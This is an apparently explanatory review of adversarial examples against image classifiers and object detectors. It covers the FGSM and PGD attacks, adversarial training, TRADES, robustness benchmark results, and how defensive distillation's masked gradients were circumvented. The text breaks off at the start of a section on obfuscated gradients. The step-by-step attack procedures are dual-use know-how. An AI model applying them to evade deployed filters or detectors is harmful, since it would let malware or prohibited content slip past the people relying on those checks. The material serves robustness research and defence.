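# Defences against digital adversarial examples, and why physical attacks remain unresolved

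## Adversarial examples, and the difference between digital and physical attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a trained model err. The best-known examples are photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a dog, and an image-recognition model labels it an aeroplane, although people still see a dog. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech, text and video models, and for malware detectors. Images remain the main case, partly because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

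Some people have an obvious motive to cause such errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of getting malware past a scanner and indecent images past a filter. It also gives a reason to look for these errors even when nobody is attacking the system. A system that fails once in a billion random trials will almost certainly pass a test of a million, but a deliberate search may find the failure.

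Most defences aim to keep a model's answer stable when its digital input changes slightly. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign alters the sign rather than editing the input directly, and the resulting change in the input is usually not slight.

### What the attacker optimises

An image classifier is a function, f, that turns a list of numbers into a label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities using the softmax function, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

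The loss, L, measures how far that answer is from the true label, y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

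Both jobs use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each input value, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, produces the whole list in one pass.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the attacker's problem in its common form:

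maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change the attacker adds, and ε is the budget for that change. The perturbation set is the set of all values of δ that satisfy the constraint. Without a constraint the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the dog with a photograph of an aeroplane, and "aeroplane" would then be the correct label.

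‖δ‖ₚ is an ℓp norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change each value by up to eight steps on the original scale. For example, the attacker may set a red value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128, and may change all the other values in the image by up to eight steps at the same time. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) treats ℓ∞ bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 as usually too small to notice.

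The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1.74, an attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white and leave the rest of the image alone, which would exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

### Why small changes add up

A very simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 input values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a cat scores +0.8.

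The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255, and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push in the same direction, so together they move it by about 0.96, and the cat's score falls from +0.8 to −0.16. (This assumes that no value sits so close to black or white that it runs out of room.)

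*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a largest change of ε to any one input, the score shifts by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. Random noise is far less effective because most of the changes cancel. If each value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift would be about 0.017. This is why a model can cope well with noisy photographs and still fail on an adversarial one.

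Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is a large change for a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they too are nearly linear. This claim has held up less well. Many deep networks are made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version generally lie on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces in the attack's direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above shows how thousands of tiny changes can combine, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

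### From the first attacks to projected gradient descent

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that researchers were already constructing them against linear spam filters in 2004. Two groups independently developed the gradient-based approach in 2013.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017) describes an attack that follows the gradient of a classifier's score downhill and moves the input back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. The attack made a linear classifier read a handwritten "3" as a "7", and it also evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. Unlike with images, an attacker cannot simply delete content from a PDF, so the paper considers attacks that add content.

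Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and often could not see the difference between the original and altered images. They also found that an example built against one network frequently fooled another, a property now known as transfer.

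Their search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every value in the image moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model with two classes, this solves the attacker's problem exactly under an ℓ∞ budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image changes, and a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it later in the step.

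The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a version of this for images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

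Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the perturbation set to the nearest point in the set. A single colour value is enough to illustrate the procedure. In this example, it starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2.

1. The attack picks a random starting point within the budget, for instance 117.
2. It computes the gradient for the current image. If the entry for this value is positive, the value goes up to 119; if negative, down to 115.
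3. It checks the budget. Should the value reach 129 after several steps upwards, the projection puts it back to 128. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255.
4. It returns to step 2 with the new image, and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks all 3,072 values of the change together until the length of the change is ε.

PGD does not always find the worst change. To see how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence of this for the networks they tried, though they concede that rare points with a much higher loss could exist. A successful PGD attack therefore proves that a model is vulnerable on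 that image, but a failed one does not prove that the model is robust there.

### Where the attacker enters

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car approaching a stop sign to distinguish digital from physical attacks. Light from the sign passes through a lens onto a sensor, the camera's processor turns the signal into an array of pixel values, software crops and resizes the array, and the model receives the result. Digital attacks change the pixels after the camera has formed the image. Physical attacks act earlier, on the object or on the image as it forms, for instance through a transparent film over the lens.

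An uploaded picture is the clearest case of a digital attack. The attacker edits the pixel values in the file, and the model receives the edited file without a camera having to photograph it. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies face recognition under this assumption. Its intended settings are social media uploads and remote identity checks, and it excludes anything a person might wear in front of a camera.

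A sticker on a stop sign is a physical attack. The attacker controls the sticker's design but not the pixel values the model receives. Printer ink, distance, viewing angle and light all change those values, so attackers usually make a pattern that works across a range of conditions.

An attack on a system that uses a camera can still be digital. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them. This attack is digital because it changes the data and not the physical scene. Most attackers have no such access. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), changing a model's input is difficult in the real world. That is fair for a car or a surveillance camera, but much less true of a website where anyone can upload a file.

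A physically realizable attack falls between these two. It is a physical attack that researchers simulate on digital images. Wu and colleagues draw the sticker onto a photograph of the sign and ignore printing and changes of viewpoint. They consider this attacker somewhat stronger than a real one, which is reasonable because a drawn sticker reaches the model undamaged. NIST uses the same phrase more broadly, for any attack that is feasible in the physical world, including one that uses printed spectacle frames. The narrower meaning is more useful for interpreting experiments, because a test with drawn stickers provides evidence about large, local changes but little about the effects of printers or weather.

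Digital attacks often make small changes and physical attacks large ones, but not always. Kurakin and colleagues printed images with faint ℓ∞ perturbations on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the classifier, although nobody had adjusted the perturbations for the camera. A digital attack can also make large changes, since drawing a black sticker over a white patch in an image file changes pixel values by as much as 255, far beyond a budget of 8.

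Still, printing an adversarial image and capturing it with a sensor can change which attack works best. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compared attacks on models that read ballots. Attacks with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets were the most effective on the digital images. After the images were printed and scanned, an attack with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, was the most effective against three of the four models.

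### Threat models and measures of accuracy

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, the attacker might want any wrong label, have full knowledge of the model, and be able to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacker's ability to edit pixels directly is often an unstated assumption.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, but can still build adversarial examples against a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the target. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a convincing threat model should at minimum let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

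An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such attacks the de facto standard for evaluation. An adaptive attack must still respect the threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An ℓ∞ attack that exceeds this limit does not break the defence, even if the result is useful. By the same logic, a sticker that fools a model defended against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 shows that the defence's claim does not extend to stickers, but does not refute the claim.

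Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then causes errors on 350 of those 900, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended error. In this example it is 39% if the attacker tries only the 900 images the model classified correctly, but papers differ on whether to include images the model already got wrong.

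Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define robust accuracy more strictly, as the probability that the model labels an image correctly and that no change within ε alters the label. With ε = 0, this is clean accuracy. The strict figure is usually impractical to compute for a deep network, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still labels correctly. The 55% in the example is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack within the same budget could lower it.

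## Adversarial training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against small digital perturbations. The trainer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. For example, if the model classifies a perturbed image of a dog as an aeroplane, it is trained on that same image with the label "dog". Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples in 2013, but their method of finding them was slow. The fast gradient sign method made such training fast enough to be practical, and PGD later provided a stronger attack to train against, though it required more computation.

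### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights, θ, that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause on it:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the perturbation set, for instance all changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section. The outer minimum is the usual training problem, with attacked images in place of the originals. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began publishing on them in 1939.

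The objective covers a whole class of attacks, whereas earlier defences often targeted one particular attack. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below about 0.69, the true class keeps more than half the probability under every change in S, so no attacker limited to S can alter the predicted label, whatever method they use.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as dog, ship and aeroplane.

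1. Draw a batch of images and their labels from the training set.
2. Run PGD on each image, holding the weights fixed. For CIFAR-10 the attack took seven steps of size 2, with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Put the attacked images through the model, compute the loss against the original labels, and backpropagate to obtain a gradient for every weight.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Then discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

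The attacked images must be discarded because they were made to fool a model whose weights have since changed. When the same photograph appears again in training, PGD attacks it from a new random starting point, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within one batch.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the perturbation is an exact maximum and the loss is smooth in the weights. In practice, neither condition holds, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and common network components are not smooth. The justification therefore rests partly on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

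The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Why training gives no guarantee

The objective would give a guarantee if training could compute the inner maximum. PGD computes only a lower bound, so a low training loss may mean either that the model is stable or that PGD missed the perturbations that would have broken it.

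The CIFAR-10 results contain a mild case of this. The trained network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the seven-step attack it had trained against, but 45.8% under a 20-step version with the same budget. No finite number of steps guarantees that an attack finds the worst-case input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that solving the problem exactly for ℓp perturbation sets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does so efficiently in all cases.

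Even if the inner maximisation were solved perfectly, adversarial training would cover only the training images. Robustness carries over to new images much less well than ordinary accuracy does. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports this difference for a RaWideResNet, one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models. The model correctly classified 99.15% of unaltered training images and 93.27% of unaltered test images, a gap of about 6 points. Under a PGD-based attack, it scored 93.44% on training images but only 73.87% on test images, a gap of almost 20 points. Several of the refinements described below aim to close this gap.

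### The linear case, and how far it extends

The linear classifier from the previous section shows what adversarial training does to a model's weights, because there the inner maximum has an exact formula. Write the score as w·x + b, and let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the answer is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves each input against the sign of its weight, and the margin falls to

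y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example the sum is 30.72, so the penalty is the 0.96 found earlier, which is more than the cat's margin of 0.8.

Adversarial training minimises the loss at this reduced margin. The trainer cannot escape the penalty by doubling all the weights, since that doubles the original margin and the penalty together. What matters is how much evidence each input supplies per unit of weight. With b set to zero and inputs measured from a neutral grey, the worst-case margin is a sum over inputs:

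Σ |wᵢ| (sᵢ − ε)

Here sᵢ is how far input i leans towards the correct answer. In the example, each input leans towards "cat" by an average of 0.026, which is less than the budget of 0.031. Every input helps the model classify the unaltered picture, but an attack can shift each one enough to make it lean away from "cat" on average.

A second classifier uses just 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 and a lean of 0.06. Its margin on the unaltered picture is lower, at 0.6, but its weights sum to 10, so the attacker can remove only 0.31, leaving a margin of 0.29. On this picture, ordinary training favours the first classifier, while adversarial training favours the second. In general, adversarial training moves weight away from large numbers of faint clues and towards clues that exceed the attacker's budget.

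Goodfellow and colleagues derived this penalty in 2014 and compared it with ℓ1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin, so the penalty has almost no further effect on an image once its margin is well above the amount the attack can remove.

Deep networks may behave similarly. For a small enough ε, the worst loss near an image is roughly the original loss plus ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so training against the attack discourages large gradients spread over many pixels. Amini and colleagues describe this as weakening "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that imperceptible changes can alter.

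The linear formula does not prove that this happens in a deep network, which has no fixed set of input weights and whose gradient changes with the image. Training can therefore shrink the gradient at the training images, or turn it in a direction that doesn't help an attacker, while leaving the network vulnerable at nearby images.

Mądry and colleagues found that, with a large ε, networks trained with the single-step fast gradient sign method learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the attack produced. These networks had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images. The one-step attack solves the inner maximisation problem exactly for a linear model, so its failure here is direct evidence that the linear explanation is incomplete.

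The failure matters in practice because one-step training takes much less compute. In its sudden form, called catastrophic overfitting, robustness to multi-step attacks collapses partway through training while the training loss still looks healthy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoids collapse in only about half its runs, and adds a guard against it. With the guard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided collapse, and a small network, ResNet-18, reached 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On a second set of attacks it scored 50.44%, against 50.51% for a network trained with multi-step PGD. Fast training can evidently match multi-step training at this scale. But four runs are too few to be sure the guard works, since a method that avoids collapse half the time would do so in four straight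 runs once in every 16 attempts.

### Changing the loss: TRADES

Training only on attacked images mixes two demands, that the model be right and that it be stable. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates them:

L(p(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original, and is zero when they are identical. The true label appears only in the first term, so the attacker in TRADES looks for the change that moves the model's probabilities furthest from the original ones, whether or not the original prediction was right.

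β sets the relative weight of accuracy and stability. Suppose a two-class problem has two candidate models. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.9, which drops to 0.6 under attack. The second gives it 0.65 with or without an attack.

The confident model has an ordinary loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23. The cautious model has an ordinary loss of 0.43 and no divergence. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.43, so the confident model has the lower total. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the totals are 1.24 and 0.43, so the cautious model's is much lower. This is consistent with Croce and colleagues' finding that most models on their leaderboard trained for ℓ∞ robustness are markedly underconfident.

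TRADES is probably not the best possible loss function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares it with a newer adversarial loss on CIFAR-100. With the same large network, the newer loss improved robust accuracy by 1.12 points and clean accuracy by 2.54 points. On photographs of house numbers, the gains were 0.29 and 0.95 points. Since both measures improved together, some of the drop in accuracy under TRADES comes from the loss function itself and is not an unavoidable result of making a network robust.

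### Perturbing the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed attacking the weights as well as the images. After PGD has perturbed the batch, their method searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further, with the change in each layer limited in proportion to the norm of that layer's weights. It then computes the training gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones.

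Training then finds weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly. This is meant to narrow the gap in robustness between training and test images. A model whose robustness depends on exact weight values has probably fitted details of the training set that are less likely to help on new photographs.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* reports that its newer loss beats this method by more than 1.2 points of robust accuracy and has higher clean accuracy. But its network was slightly larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

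Two simpler techniques serve a similar purpose. Early stopping keeps the version of the model that did best under attack on held-out images during training. Weight averaging uses a running average of the model's weights over many training steps. Croce and colleagues found that the best entries on their leaderboard were still variants of PGD training, enhanced with techniques like these and extra data.

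### More images, larger networks and gradual attacks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adding more is the most direct way to narrow a gap between training and test performance. Some researchers added real photographs from other sources, while others made synthetic ones with generative models. An entry from 2021 used a million synthetic images, later work used up to 50 million, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million.

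The quality of the generated images also matters. It is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. Bartoldson and colleagues built seven training sets with FIDs from about 35 down to 1.65, and trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on them. They then fitted formulas that predict the adversarial loss from network size and the number and quality of the images.

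The fits show how best to divide additional computation between a larger network and more images. With the worst images, a tenfold increase in computation should go mostly into the network, making it about 5.4 times as large, with 1.9 times as many images. Adding images is more worthwhile when they are better, so with images of FID 1.76 the network should be about 3.6 times as large, with 2.7 times as many images. Earlier record-holding models had departed from the best split, and by correcting this the team matched the previous record with 20% less training computation.

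Larger networks help because a robust classifier may need a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out in 2017. It has to separate whole boxes of possible images around each image, not just the images themselves. When Mądry's team trained very small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

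Curriculum training tries to avoid this failure by starting with weak attacks and making them stronger. One version raises ε from near zero to its full value, and another increases the number of attack steps. The linear formula suggests why this could help. An input with a lean of 0.026 is worth using when ε is 4/255, or 0.016, but not when it is 8/255, or 0.031. Starting with weak attacks lets the model use many inputs before it has to abandon those with a small lean. However, the training recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues list includes no such schedule, so a curriculum does not seem necessary for high robust accuracy in large networks.

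### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, tracks progress under a fixed budget and a common set of attacks. The table gives milestones for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In model names such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width relative to a standard version.

| Year | Model | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
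|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wide ResNet | PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra images and data augmentation | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Better synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Altered architecture | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | Filter added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

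The 2017 figure comes from 20-step PGD and the others from AutoAttack, which is generally stronger, so the table probably understates the improvement. Handwritten digits were much easier to defend from the beginning. The 2017 digit network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack its creators tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Unlike the other rows, the last row, MeanSparse, is a filter for models that have already had adversarial training. A network's internal features come in channels, each responding to some pattern in the image. Amini and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training images. If a value is within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation of its channel's mean, the filter replaces it with that mean. The small variations this removes carry little information about the label, but an attacker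 can change many of them at once.

The filter's width must be chosen carefully. On a RaWideResNet, a threshold of 0.25 standard deviations raised accuracy under a PGD-based attack from 73.87% to 74.74% and hardly affected clean accuracy. At 0.5 standard deviations, robust accuracy fell to 72.37%, lower than with no filter. The filter does not bring the same benefit to networks with ordinary training.

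The latest improvement in the record is less trustworthy than the earlier ones because the filter's output is constant inside the blocked range. Its gradient there is zero, so an attack that follows gradients gets no signal. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this masking. They also tried attacks that do not use gradients, and the filtered model was again more robust. Adaptive attacks lowered its robust accuracy slightly but left it well above that of the unfiltered model. These results reasonably support a real gain, though its exact size remains uncertain.

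When Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*, the MeanSparse model was still the best CIFAR-10 entry, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The average over all 98 entries was 53.44%, and the newest model on the whole leaderboard dated from 2024. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

Some later work focuses on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, adds a component to the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This raised robust accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by 4.99 points but modestly reduced clean accuracy.

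ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is a harder test, and RobustBench uses half the budget there, 4/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% robust accuracy for a large network trained against an attack with only two steps. The best entry in Bunzel's survey is again a MeanSparse model, built on the Swin-L transformer, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Without the filter, Swin-L had 59.56% robust accuracy.

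Adversarially trained networks can now correctly classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images under attacks that would fool an undefended network on nearly all of them. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that this robustness will plateau with further scaling. The robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary models.

### Adversarial training for object detectors

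A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector, like those used in cars and surveillance cameras, outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Its training loss typically has three parts, which measure errors in the class, in the position and size of the box, and in whether the box contains an object.

The inner maximum therefore has several possible targets. An attacker can make the detector miss a pedestrian, label a bus as a train, report objects that aren't there, or misplace the bounding boxes. A perturbation that maximises one part of the loss may barely affect another. Classes with many objects can also dominate training, leaving rarer ones vulnerable. Earlier methods addressed these difficulties by treating the attack as several tasks at once, weighting the classes, or starting from a network already adversarially trained as a classifier.

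In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) compared digital attacks as sources of training data. They fine-tuned two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on attacked images from a standard collection of everyday photographs. They then measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

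The table gives YOLOv3's mAP, in per cent, under two of the attacks, chosen to illustrate the main result. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features and disrupts both boxes and labels, while EBAD aims to change the labels. The EBAD budget was 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, which visibly distorts the picture.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Unaltered test images | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
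| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on either attack protected well against that attack and less well against the other. Training on a mixture of the two kept nearly all the resistance to OSFD, raised the score against EBAD by 11 points compared with training on OSFD alone, and lowered the score on unaltered images by only half a point. Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks with different aims complement each other, and the results for these two attacks support that conclusion well.

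Mixing unaltered images into the training set did more harm than good. A detector fine-tuned entirely on images from a third attack, CAA, scored 53.0% against OSFD. When only a quarter of its training images were attacked, that score fell to 23.0%, while its score on unaltered images rose by about two points.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The classifiers became robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. The masks were fixed patterns rather than worst-case perturbations, so the result is more about the choice of training examples than the min-max method.

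The detector experiments also depart from the min-max method. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned on images attacked in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method attacks the current model at every training step. Computing time is a likely reason. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on the team's hardware, so attacking 5,000 images would take about 61 hours, and repeating that for each of the 50 passes in YOLOv3's training would take more than four months.

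A detector trained on such a fixed set may learn to cope with those perturbations while new ones still fool it. The main text does not make clear whether the team rebuilt the test attacks against each defended detector, and some of the scores suggest that it did not. The detector trained on EBAD images scored 68.7% on unaltered photographs but 70.0% on photographs under a weaker EBAD attack. An attack designed for that detector should have lowered its score. The table is therefore better evidence of resistance to attacks made for the original detector than to attacks adapted to the defence.

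## Defences that only appear to work

A model can withstand an attack without being robust, because the defence may only have made the model's errors harder to find. Many defences from 2015 to 2020 had high reported accuracy under attack, then lost most of it when someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Attacks such as PGD rely on the gradient at the current image. If that gradient is zero, wrong or random, the attack stalls even when the model would misclassify a nearby image. Researchers call this gradient masking.

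### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the earliest defences for deep networks. It divides the network's class scores, z, by a constant, T, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 in the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If two classes score 5 and 0, the first gets a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 but 51.2% at T = 100. The defence has four steps.

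1. Train a network at a high temperature, for instance T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities for each one. A handwritten 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images and at the same temperature, with these probabilities as the labels.
4. Use the second network at T = 1 to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the second network from becoming overconfident, so that its output would change more gradually around each image. They also showed that raising the temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input if the scores stay fixed. In their tests on handwritten digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%.

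However, training at T = 100 makes the scores about 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network scores the true class 5 points above each of nine others, which gives that class a probability of about 94%. At T = 100, the network needs a lead of 500 points for the same probability. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the scores for an image added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

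At test time the temperature returns to 1, but the scores remain large. With a lead of 500 points, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged.

Dividing every score by the distillation temperature T doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's label stays the same. An attacker can therefore divide the scores by T before the softmax, recover a usable gradient, and find images that fool the original network too. Carlini and Wagner made this change, along with two smaller ones, to an attack that alters a few pixels at a time. Its success rate against a distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on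 average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that distillation offered any protection.

The same pair introduced stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). These attacks compare the scores directly and bypass the softmax, so nothing rounds to zero. They succeeded on every image tested, for both digits and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the attacks slightly harder. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the change needed rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still about a third of the length of a full 8/255 change to every value. On digits, varying the temperature between 1 and 100 had no measurable effect on this length.

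One detail remained unexplained. Dividing the scores by T did not rescue the fast gradient sign method, which still failed against distilled networks.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They altered images until an ordinary network was very confident in the wrong labels, then showed the same images to the distilled network. When the ordinary network's confidence was high enough, nearly all the images fooled the distilled network too. This is a useful test for any defence, because hiding a model's gradient doesn't stop an attacker from using another model's. A follow-up, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepts that attackers can evade the original version and proposes a variant.

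### Three ways to obscure a gradient

Some networks learn misleading gradients during training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead studied defences whose design itself makes the gradient useless. They called such gradients obfuscated and described three forms.

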